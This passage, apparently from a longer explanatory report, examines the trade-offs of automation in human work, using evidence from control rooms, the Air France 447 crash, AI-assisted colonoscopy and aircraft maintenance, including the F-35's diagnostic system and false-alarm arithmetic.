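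Complacency and automation bias can be difficult to tell apart after an incident because either can lead to the same outcome, such as an overheated plant. A complacent operator may never have looked at the gauge, while one with automation bias may have looked at it and believed the computer instead. The remedies differ, since a reminder to look at the gauge won't help an operator who saw the reading and discounted it.

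### Testing the trade-off

An early test, published in 1995, automated a navigation task with a computer adviser called an expert system and left people different amounts of control. The researchers then made the adviser fail and measured how long people took to decide without it. They also measured situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping more control helped preserve awareness, and the researchers attributed much of the loss of awareness to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

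More automation seems to help more while it works but do more harm when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine does more of one stage of a task or takes on a later stage as well. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives alarms as an example. An alarm that identifies the specific problem has a higher degree of automation than a general warning, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

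Several members of that group tested the effect in 2014 in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. They collected 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and then by how well people did with them. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The averages were:

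| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit for routine performance is the best supported of these results. The decline after a breakdown is also statistically significant, but the result for awareness barely reaches the usual threshold for significance and the result for workload narrowly misses it. Results also varied widely between studies. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a dynamic control task, both awareness and workload tended to rise with automation.

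The correlations measure how consistent an effect was, not how large. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the correlations are based on the order of the results, with differences that weren't statistically significant treated as ties. A delay of half a second could therefore count as much as a delay of half a minute. A designer can't use the table to estimate how much a particular increase in automation would reduce safety.

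### The claimed threshold

The researchers also looked for a point at which the trade-off becomes much worse, and identified it as the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. A computer crosses this boundary when, besides reporting that a valve has stuck, it tells the operator what to do about it.

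Choosing an action may help operators keep track of what the plant is doing. To decide between closing a second valve and shutting down the process, an operator has to consider the current state of the plant and what each action would do. People also tend to remember something better if they produced it themselves. When the computer makes the choice, the operator can approve it without thinking it through, and may then know too little about the plant when the computer fails.

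Six of the 18 studies compared designs on both sides of the boundary. In these studies, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers recommended that operators stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern. They also rejected the rule that a medium level of automation is best, since every increase seemed to add risk.

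The correlation of −0.90 is, on its own, weak evidence for a general threshold. The published results for the individual studies indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and those two came from overlapping research teams. The researchers also identified the boundary after seeing the data. The explanation is still plausible and worth testing on new designs.

### The nuclear control room studies

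Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, questioned whether the trade-off applies to professional operators. Students had taken part in all but four of the 18 experiments, typically learning a laboratory task shortly before the test. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed four studies that used simulators of industrial plants, mostly in a Norwegian research laboratory.

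A 2009 experiment seemed likely to put people out of the loop. Automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, while operators who weren't used to such a system stood ready to help if something failed. The researchers looked for lapses using measures of awareness and performance, video recordings, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also recorded when a crew appeared to have lost track. They found 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they seemed to be in it. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, the experiment varied factors such as staffing and displays, not the level of automation, so it couldn't show what effect a lower level would have had.

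The oldest study, from 1998, had a different problem. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. In the reanalysis, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these labels by measuring how many automatic devices were involved, how long each was active and how much the operators did by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. The level of automation in a whole plant seems difficult to separate from the work people are doing at the time.

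The other two studies, both from 2002, varied the automation of operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that control room staff follow. In the first, at the French utility EDF, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, but automation had no detectable effect on their awareness, workload or handling of failures. These results partly support the trade-off at best, but the test was weak because the participants worked alone and didn't have to use the computerised procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe most of them as engineers in one passage and as licensed operators in another.

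The last experiment is the most important because licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also didn't observe the predicted effects on workload or performance during failures.

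Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment didn't test their prediction. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer itself stops working or gives the wrong instruction. In the experiment, the computer was helping crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was in a valve that didn't close, not in the computer. A better computer might well help people deal with a broken valve.

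This objection is strong. The experiment is still relevant, because operators have to deal with faulty plants as well as faulty computers, and a design that helps them with faulty plants is valuable. But the experiment can't show whether the crew would cope if the automated procedure became unavailable halfway through.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure operators' awareness. The experiment measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given time, while Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether operators knew the current values. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that their measure responded to changes in the scenario and had worked well in another experiment. That is some reason to trust it, but the measure still leaves out part of what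 an operator needs to know to take over.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the experiment for having only eight crews in each condition, which might have been too few to detect a difference. It didn't measure routine performance either, so it couldn't compare the two halves of the trade-off. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to what the crews did than to these ratings.

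The two bodies of research differ so much in participants and tasks that it is hard to tell why they disagree. Licensed operators have years of knowledge and work in crews whose members can correct each other. Students in a laboratory usually have neither advantage, but laboratory tasks can isolate the moment when an aid fails. Existing studies rarely test professional operators during that kind of failure. Of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't use students, three measured awareness and found that automation had no effect on it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect on that either. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for simple tasks but largely untested for experts whose automation fails.

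In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning disagreed with David Kaber about how to respond to such inconsistent evidence. They report that Kaber also saw the inconsistency but wanted more detailed models of the levels, and thought designers should keep the existing ones until something better appeared. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, and quoted a 1985 prediction that the huge quantity of human performance data such models need would probably never exist.

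Jamieson and Skraaning also cited a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had first based their policies on a fixed hierarchy of levels, then abandoned it because pilots mix manual and automatic flying in ways that don't fit a single ranking. They suggested that researchers should instead build prototypes, test them in realistic work and draw general principles from the results. They are right that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a poor prediction reliable, but their proposal is slow for an engineer who has to choose a design this year. They also accept that the levels may make useful predictions for simple work.

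### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows what a forced takeover can be like for professionals. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a condition in which the wings lose much of their lift.

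The 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs what followed. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, yet the crew never identified the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to make sense of a situation he had not seen begin. Less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

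Much of this resembles Bainbridge's account. The automation handled the easy part of the flight and returned control when its information became unreliable, so the pilots had to fly by hand with poor information and almost no time to prepare. The investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

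Lack of practice is at most part of the explanation. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the warning back. The investigators also thought that guidance bars on the pilots' displays, which disappeared and reappeared, might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Either more manual flying or clearer feedback might have helped the crew.

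The accident shows that a takeover can fail even when the original fault is brief and the aircraft remains flyable. A single accident can't show how often takeovers fail. The investigators reviewed earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings, and those crews had landed safely. The accident also doesn't show that the crew would have been safer flying by hand across the Atlantic, since fatigue would have brought its own dangers.

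### Skill loss among endoscopists

It is hard to tell from accidents how quickly skills fade, because investigators seldom know how well the same people would have done earlier. Medicine allows a more direct comparison. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the video as the doctor watches.

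*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of four Polish centres, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 patients examined before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 examined afterwards. The six-percentage-point fall was statistically significant, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

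The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study design can't establish that AI caused it. The researchers compared different patients at different times, and the later patients might have had fewer adenomas or the doctors might have been busier. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all without it, would give much stronger evidence.

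It is also unclear what the doctors would have lost. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it would be surprising if a few months had erased that much skill. They may instead have become used to letting the AI draw their attention to suspicious areas, and searched less carefully when it was absent. If so, the decline might be easy to reverse. To tell whether the doctors had lost skill or changed their habits, researchers would need to follow them after they had gone back to working without AI for some time.

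The AI in these clinics only highlighted possible growths, and the doctor still decided what each one was and whether to remove it. The AI was therefore on the safer side of the threshold proposed in the 2014 meta-analysis. If later studies confirm that it weakened the doctors' unaided performance, then leaving the choice of action to a person won't alone preserve the skill of noticing what needs attention.

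## How fault diagnosis passes from the mechanic to the machine

An aircraft mechanic now often starts from a possible fault that a computer has flagged. Most repairs have five steps: detecting that something is wrong, isolating the cause, choosing a repair, carrying it out and testing the result. The first four resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. Computers have taken over much of the detecting and isolating but very little of the physical work.

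### One repair in five steps

If the engine's hot-air valve sticks half shut, people using gauges and a paper manual must do all the interpreting themselves. Built-in test equipment lets a component check itself. A health management system monitors the condition of the whole machine, combines reports from its components and often proposes the repair. Machine-learning prediction estimates which parts will soon fail, using a statistical model that engineers fit to records from many aircraft. An airline may use all four methods on the same aircraft.

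| Step | Gauges and manual | Built-in test | Health management system | Machine-learning prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pilot or mechanic | The component's own test circuit | Central computer | Model, ideally before the failure |
| Isolation | Mechanic | Test circuit, then mechanic | Computer, with the mechanic checking | Model, then engineer or mechanic |
| Choice of repair | Mechanic | Mechanic | Computer proposes, mechanic decides | Maintenance planners |
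| Execution | Mechanic | Mechanic | Mechanic | Mechanic |
| Test | Mechanic | Mechanic, using the test circuit | Computer, with the mechanic confirming | Mechanic |

With gauges, somebody has to notice a sign such as a needle showing low pressure and record it in the aircraft's log. People easily miss a slow change, and an entry such as "air pressure low" gives the mechanic little information. Built-in test equipment compares a valve's position with the one its controller commanded and produces a fault code if they disagree. According to *Automation*, it can run this check continuously or when a mechanic asks, using logic based on the ways a component might fail. The equipment typically fails when something unusual happens or when two faults occur together.

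A health management system combines codes and readings from many components into one fault message. This spares the mechanic a long list of codes with the same cause, but a single wrong or missing input can distort the message. A predictive model uses readings from many earlier flights and may produce a warning while a valve still works. It can also flag a healthy valve or miss a kind of wear that was rare in the records.

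Isolating the cause is usually harder than noticing the problem. A low pressure reading could come from a stuck valve, a leaking duct, a faulty controller or a bad pressure sensor. Following the fault isolation manual, the mechanic starts from the symptom and takes measurements until only one cause remains. If a measurement is wrong, or the manual omits the real cause, the mechanic may remove a working part.

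Built-in test equipment uses its own signals to identify a suspect component. It has trouble distinguishing a stuck valve from a faulty position sensor that shows the valve as stuck, because the same sensor supplies the evidence in both cases. A health management system can compare that sensor's reading with other data. If the pressure further along the duct is also low, the position sensor is probably right, so the system identifies the valve as the fault. This diagnosis may still be wrong if the duct is leaking, since a leak also lowers the pressure. A predictive model may detect that the valve opens more slowly than the same valve on other aircraft, but not whether the valve or its controller is worn, so an engineer has to find the cause by older methods.

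Some evidence suggests that computer help improves diagnosis. *Automation* describes the US Air Force's Integrated Maintenance Information System, a portable computer that showed mechanics an aircraft's maintenance history and connected to its built-in test equipment. In direct comparisons, mechanics worked faster and made fewer diagnostic errors with the system than with manual methods. However, the comparisons are decades old, and they did not test a computer working without a mechanic.

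To choose a repair and write the work order, someone has to combine the diagnosis with practical information, such as which spares are in stock and when the aircraft next has to fly. A mechanic using gauges or built-in tests may order a new component when cleaning a connector would have been enough. If a health management system proposes the replacement and orders the part, any error in isolating the fault carries over into the order. When the system predicts a failure, the choice is mainly about when to do the repair, and planners can act too early or too late.

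The mechanic then does the physical work, whether a person or a machine made the diagnosis, using the work order and tools to fit the new valve. This work can damage a seal or leave a connector loose, however good the diagnosis was.

For the final test, a mechanic with gauges runs the system and checks that the pressure returns to normal. Built-in test equipment repeats its check, and a health management system can verify that the replacement works with the rest of the aircraft. Each result applies only to the conditions during the test. A valve that sticks in the cold at high altitude may pass in a warm hangar. If the sensor is at fault, repeating the built-in test will also repeat the original mistake. After a predictive replacement, a pass is even weaker evidence, because the old valve would probably have passed too.

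### From "what broke?" to "what will break, and when?"

A mechanic diagnosing a problem looks for a fault that already exists in the aircraft, while prediction concerns a failure that hasn't happened yet and that the airline will try to prevent.

Automated diagnosis can use small changes that might not justify any maintenance by themselves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the examples of a slight rise in engine vibration and a gradual change in hydraulic pressure. A model that compares these changes with the history of similar aircraft may show that a part needs attention. The airline can then replace the part during planned downtime, based on its condition instead of a fixed schedule. The article presents this as one of AI's most practical uses in aviation but doesn't report how often the warnings are right.

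It is difficult for an airline to check whether a model predicts failures accurately. Every valve fails eventually, so a useful prediction has to include a period, such as a 70% chance that the valve will fail within 50 flights. If the airline leaves the valve in place and it lasts for 60 flights, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, because it gave the valve a 30% chance of lasting longer than 50. To check the model, the airline would have to leave, say, 100 valves with the same warning in place and see whether about 70 fail within 50 flights, but it would then suffer the failures that it bought the model to avoid.

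Suppose an airline removes a valve as soon as a model warns that it will stick, and a workshop finds that it opens and shuts normally. The warning may have been false, or the valve may have had 20 flights left. Workshop staff can learn more by taking it apart and looking for wear, but they still can't tell on which flight it would have stuck. If they record it as a good part, a correct warning may be counted as a false alarm. If the airline counts every removal as a failure prevented, it will count false alarms as correct warnings.

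When a model predicts failures well, mechanics remove parts before they fail, so engineers also have fewer failures from which to improve the model. They could run some of the removed parts to failure on a test rig, or leave suspect parts in service where a failure would be harmless, which rules out any part that keeps the aircraft flying.

Removing a part early can be the right decision even if the part would probably have lasted. Suppose replacing a valve early costs $10,000, a failure in service costs $50,000, and a valve that survives the period costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is $50,000 times the probability of failure, so early replacement is cheaper whenever that probability is above 20%. At 25%, the airline should replace the valve, although three out of four would have survived the period. The mechanics would mostly be removing valves that still worked, and might understandably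 conclude that the model was useless.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular aircraft. Suppose the valve has a fault on 1 flight in 1,000. The detector gives an alarm on 95% of flights with a fault and on 1% of flights without one. Bayes' rule, which combines these rates with how common the fault is, gives the probability that an alarm is real:

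P(fault | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The top line is the probability that a flight has both a fault and an alarm. The bottom line is the probability of an alarm with or without a fault. Only about 9% of alarms are therefore real. It may be easier to see why by counting 100,000 flights, of which 100 have a fault:

| False-alarm rate | Faults with an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
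|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of healthy flights produce an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, mechanics will find nothing wrong about ten times for every real fault. They have good reason to doubt any one alarm, but a mechanic who dismissed them all would miss every fault the detector had found. With a 0.1% rate, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false, so it deserves a proper check but usually doesn't justify replacing an expensive part. With a 0.01% rate, nine alarms in ten are real, and the greater danger may be automation bias, where the mechanic fits a new valve without looking for other causes.

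Catching more faults does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all 100 faults but still gave an alarm on 1% of healthy flights, that share would stay at about 9%. Reducing false alarms raises it far more, but designers often do this by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, which can make the detector miss more faults.

The mechanic can be much more confident in the detector when it gives no alarm. With the 1% rate, only 5 of the 98,906 flights without an alarm have a fault, or about 1 in 20,000. A mechanic could reasonably distrust this detector's alarms but rely on it when it gives none, so asking whether mechanics "trust the system" is too vague.

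A second check can make an alarm much more informative. Suppose the mechanic tests the valve with a separate gauge, which indicates a fault in 90% of faulty valves and 5% of healthy ones. If the gauge also indicates a fault, the probability that the valve is faulty rises from 9% after the alarm alone to about 63%. This assumes that the gauge and the detector make their mistakes independently. Repeating the built-in test wouldn't meet that condition if both results came from the same damaged sensor.

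Aircraft also have many detectors. If 100 of them each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a healthy flight, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of those flights would have at least one. Maintenance crews could therefore have many false alarms to investigate even if the rate for each detector seems excellent.

### The F-35's health-reporting system

According to slides from the PHM Society (2009), the designers of the F-35 fighter wanted the aircraft's health management to eliminate false alarms, faults that mechanics can't reproduce on the ground, and the removal of parts that then pass a workshop retest. Taken literally, these aims were unrealistic, because some real faults appear only in flight. Failing to reproduce a fault on the ground therefore doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

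The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) was meant to connect the aircraft's health reports with maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how the data travel. During a flight, a portable memory device called the "brick" stores maintenance data, including health codes. After landing, personnel transfer the data to the squadron's server. Maintainers use rugged laptops to read technical information and record their work. Data also pass through a national server to a single central unit owned by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

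The programme had also planned a downlink for health data, but AIN (2015) reported that the programme had deferred it after tests revealed a need for stronger security.

Much of the trouble came from records, not from sensors on the aircraft. ALIS holds electronic records that help maintainers know that individual parts are safe for flight. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), testimony to Congress, reported that users at all five bases GAO visited had frequently found these records incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS could then signal that an aircraft shouldn't fly when it was ready. In such a case the part may be sound, and inspecting it won't correct the record.

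GAO found that, over six months in 2019, users at one location had between zero and 400 problems a week with electronic records, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bloomberg News' *F-35's $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reports that maintenance crews at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have captured. That is roughly the full-time work of three to five people.

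The Pentagon's operational test office found similar problems. According to Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions*, maintainers often had to enter data by hand for functions that should have been automatic. The data was bad partly because contractors didn't rely on ALIS for their own work and didn't always enter information correctly.

A squadron commander told GAO that in wartime his unit would accept the risk of missing or incorrect ALIS data and fly anyway. This may be sensible if most groundings are mistaken, but the squadron would also lose the protection of any correct warning.

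These accounts show that the problems were real and widespread, but the Defense Department hadn't measured how much they reduced the number of aircraft ready to fly. Users also told GAO that some tasks ran faster, and even *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*, a hostile opinion article in The National Interest, acknowledged that a software patch had helped filter out false alarms.

ALIS could also miss problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, the test office found that ALIS couldn't automatically log instabilities in the aircraft's mission systems, some of which might require the pilot to reset a system in flight. Pilots usually didn't log them by hand, so an engineer looking only at the maintenance records would underestimate how often these faults occurred.

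The department began upgrading ALIS to a successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), in January 2020. It is slightly unclear whether the upgrade is finished, because GAO writes in one status note that ALIS has become ODIN, and in another that the department will adopt the new name when the upgrade is complete. In April 2026 the department gave GAO evidence that it now measures how ODIN affects the fleet and how well ODIN performs, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks. GAO, which had first recommended performance measures for ALIS in 2014, accepted the evidence and closed its recommendations, but measuring ODIN's performance doesn't mean that it performs well.

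GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The F-35 programme office identified slow repairs and difficulty buying parts as root causes, along with problems such as corrosion, so it would be wrong to blame the decline on ALIS. But almost 25 years after it began, the programme still wasn't making full use of prediction in ordering spare parts. Officials said that maintainers had waited for parts to run out before ordering more, instead of using available data to predict when to order.

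### Inspection robots and image analysis

Many defects, such as dents, small cracks and corrosion, produce no fault code, so somebody has to look for them. *A comprehensive review of robotics-aided aircraft non-destructive inspection towards the smart hangar* (Plastropoulos, Zolotas and Avdelidis, 2025) examines a routine check that older Boeing 737s need every 90 days, 600 flying hours or 300 flights, whichever comes first. Visual inspections make up 24 of the check's 31 tasks.

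Robots have done some aircraft inspection experimentally for decades. A crawler from Carnegie Mellon University first inspected a DC-9 in 1994, holding on with suction cups and using an electromagnetic probe to look for cracks and corrosion. Crawlers are still better suited than drones to methods that need contact with the surface. Drones mostly take photographs, and they can photograph the tops of the wings and fuselage without anyone working at height.

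Some inspection drones have moved beyond trials. The review reports that Delta's maintenance division received approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2024 to use autonomous drones for visual inspections, and planned to introduce them in Atlanta in 2025. Two companies, Mainblades and Donecle, already sell drone inspection as a service. Military & Aerospace Electronics claims that many operators now combine drones with image analysis, but it names none and gives no numbers. Software compares the drones' photographs with earlier inspections or known patterns of damage and picks out areas for a closer look, but certified inspectors still decide whether the aircraft is airworthy.

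Other systems remain demonstrations or research. Airbus presented its "Hangar of the Future" in 2016 with a drone that could inspect an entire aircraft in 30 minutes. A related ground robot navigated around an aircraft by recognising features such as its windows and landing gear, but its developers didn't report its navigation accuracy or the total inspection time. Another navigation system for hangar robots could update only about once every three seconds, which would be slow in a hangar full of moving people and equipment.

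Claims about time saved also need care. Plastropoulos and colleagues estimate that a mechanic needs nine minutes to inspect an aileron, a hinged control surface on the wing, in normal working conditions, and that a drone needs four minutes to film it. They calculated these times for a proposed procedure rather than measuring them in a trial. The four minutes cover only the filming, and an inspector may still have to review the images and look more closely at anything suspicious.

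Checking a machine's findings can take substantial work. *Industry 5.0 in aircraft production and MRO* (Moenck, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that scans the combustion chambers of aircraft engines for cracks. Its developers made the software very sensitive so that it would catch every crack, but it also flags many harmless scratches. A person has to check the results to remove the false alarms and meet certification requirements. Inspectors can do this in virtual reality, turning and enlarging a three-dimensional scan instead of bending over the real part under ultraviolet light.

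An older experiment supports this division of work. *Automation* describes a study by Hou, Lin and Drury that compared five ways of inspecting circuit boards, including people alone, computers alone and combinations of the two. The best results came when the computer searched for possible defects and a person, with or without computer help, decided which ones mattered. This suggests that a machine can be useful for searching even if its judgement is poor. However, circuit boards are much more uniform than an aircraft that has been flying for 20 years, so the study doesn't show how well the combination would work for inspecting aircraft.

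### Why people still do most repairs

A robot needs a good view of the surface to detect a crack. To repair the damage, it would also have to reach the part, remove the right amount of material and respond if the part didn't match the plan. Factories make this easier by presenting the same part in the same position thousands of times, but aircraft arrive for repair with different histories, and damage can be almost anywhere.

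Mechanics can't easily repair carbon-fibre structures by riveting on a plate, as they would with metal, so they grind a shallow, funnel-shaped hollow around the damage and bond in a patch. Moenck and colleagues explain that because each defect is different, highly skilled mechanics usually do the grinding by hand, and they have trouble reproducing the planned shape exactly.

One machine, which attaches to the aircraft with suction cups, automates only part of this job. The mechanic moves a milling tool across the surface while a motor controls the depth of the cut. The mechanic can react to anything unexpected, and the machine cuts to the planned shape more consistently than a person could.

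Landing gear is somewhat easier to automate. Industrial robots commonly grind away defects, which raises productivity and protects workers from dust and noise. But Moenck and colleagues think complete automation isn't feasible because the parts vary so much in shape and corrode in unpredictable places. Workers will probably still have to handle the unusual cases.

After the grinding, an engineer must decide whether enough sound metal remains for the part to fly again. Software may eventually help by finding similar past repairs, but regulation is likely to keep an engineer in this role for the near future. Nobody has yet settled how to prove that such software is reliable, or who would be liable if it approved a part that later broke.

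## Who guides whom in aircraft maintenance

Either the mechanic or a computer suggests the cause of a fault, depending on the level of automation. With little automation, a mechanic who learns that a pilot has reported low air pressure might suspect a sticking valve, work out what readings it would produce, and take a measurement to check. If the measurement doesn't fit, the mechanic thinks of another cause. With a lot of automation, a health management system suggests the cause and the repair, and the mechanic carries out the repair. The manual work may be the same in both cases, but in the second the mechanic may never form a theory about why the valve failed.

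This is a difference of degree, because a mechanic with a paper fault isolation manual also follows somebody else's plan. But that mechanic takes every measurement and may doubt the plan if one looks odd. If a computer displays only its recommendation, the mechanic doesn't see those intermediate results and may discover that the diagnosis was wrong only when the new valve doesn't fix the fault.

### Twelve mechanics compare old and new aircraft

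NLR's *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), a study by A.C. Nabben of the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, asked 12 licensed mechanics how their work had changed. Six had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90 in the Dutch armed forces, and six from the Boeing 737 to the 787 at the airline KLM. The NH90 and the 787 are digital aircraft, in which computers largely run and diagnose the systems. The two groups described similar changes, so the study reports their answers together, following a task from start to finish.

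**Receiving the task.** A job on the older aircraft began with a complaint in a paper logbook, whereas a job on the digital aircraft arrived on a computer, often with a proposed repair and links to the relevant procedures. The system had therefore interpreted the fault before the mechanic heard of it. It could also send information during flight, which gave the mechanic time to prepare. In scheduled maintenance, however, mechanics sometimes had less guidance than before. Because the aircraft types were new, the work orders weren't always as detailed as the old ones, and mechanics had to judge for themselves which procedure applied.

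The new manuals work like websites. When preparing a job, mechanics found it hard to get an overview because parts of a procedure were in different places, and the format discouraged them from printing pages to keep beside the aircraft. They also had more planning to do. One circuit breaker may serve several systems, and the aircraft may shut some systems down to limit its electrical load, so a mechanic who starts one job can disable something a colleague is testing. Even with a recommendation to replace a valve, mechanics still have to work out together which other jobs can safely go on at the same time.

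Mechanics removed and installed many parts on the older aircraft, but on the digital ones they solved most problems with computer tests and resets in the cockpit. Physical repairs were much the same as before, although they more often meant replacing a complete unit.

The information mechanics received had changed more. The old systems gave parameters, such as a pressure, while the new ones often gave results or recommendations. Mechanics couldn't always tell which data the system had used, or how the proposed repair related to the original problem. They generally trusted the system anyway and felt well supported. They described the job as following the advice precisely, step by step, with less room for interpretation. They also said that a mechanic should never assume they know better than the system.

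Following the steps precisely can be difficult. One procedure required the mechanic to turn on the hydraulics, but the test failed if they were already on. The mechanic had to work out whether the order of the steps protected someone's safety or was needed only by the computer program. The mechanic needs to understand the system to tell the difference, and although obeying a programming quirk only wastes time, ignoring a safety step could be dangerous.

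When closing a task, mechanics had more records to complete, and accuracy mattered more because the data would be used to make predictions. At this stage the mechanic supplies information to the machine, and a careless entry could make its later advice worse.

The mechanics' role also changed when the fault isolation manual didn't contain the answer, and they went back to forming and testing their own theories. They said the answer was usually missing because several events had combined in a way nobody had programmed into the system. They could refer the problem to the engineering department, but that might delay the aircraft, so they first tried to solve it themselves. They reset systems, combined information and consulted colleagues, and some shared pictures in a group chat.

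The study supports the contrast for ordinary repairs but not for the whole job. The mechanics follow the machine when it has a solution and take over when it doesn't, which leaves them with the hardest cases, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators. Still, they thought the mental work was no more complex than before, and perhaps less, once they were used to the digital aircraft. They needed less detailed knowledge of individual components but had to understand how the systems affected one another. Some mechanical specialists felt they were turning into avionics specialists, who work on aircraft electronics, and KLM combined the two roles in one person.

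### Do mechanics lose their skills?

The mechanics weren't worried about losing their own knowledge and skills. They said their generation still wanted to know how things worked. Maintenance instructors were much more worried. In two workshops at a European training seminar in 2015, 43 of them discussed the risks of automation. They feared mechanics would lose their troubleshooting skills, trust computers they didn't understand, and become unwilling to think. Some complained that training was getting shorter as aircraft became more complex.

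These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups may have had different people in mind. The mechanics had learned to diagnose faults on older aircraft such as the Lynx. They were unsure about their successors, who might be more used to following automation without questioning it. Instructors, who spend their days with trainees, could reasonably be more worried.

Both groups could also have been wrong. The instructors listed their concerns just after hearing a five-minute presentation about the risks of automation, which may have influenced their answers. The mechanics were judging their own abilities, and a faded skill is hard to notice until you need it. Nobody tested whether the mechanics could still diagnose a fault without the computer.

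Research on other skills gives the instructors some support. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found substantial loss when people didn't use a skill. According to NLR, the analysis also found that complex mental skills fade more than complex physical ones. If this applies to maintenance, a mechanic on a digital aircraft would still be able to fit a valve, but might gradually lose the ability to work out whether the valve caused the fault. The loss would depend on how often the computer fails to provide an answer, since those cases give mechanics practice.

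*Automation* compares this to a shop whose cashiers no longer calculate change. The shop can hire from a larger pool of people, but they may be unable to serve customers if the cash register breaks. The chapter assumed that aviation already had plenty of skilled mechanics, which may no longer be true. In Airbus' *Preserving MRO expertise in the age of technology*, Maria Aguirre, who manages helicopter maintenance for the company in North America, warns that retirements could leave a gap in knowledge that automation can't fill. Airbus has moved some experienced technicians from repairs to teaching. Aguirre also argues that experienced mechanics notice strange sounds or vibrations that automated systems might miss. This is plausible, but it is a manager's opinion in a company interview, and she gives no figures.

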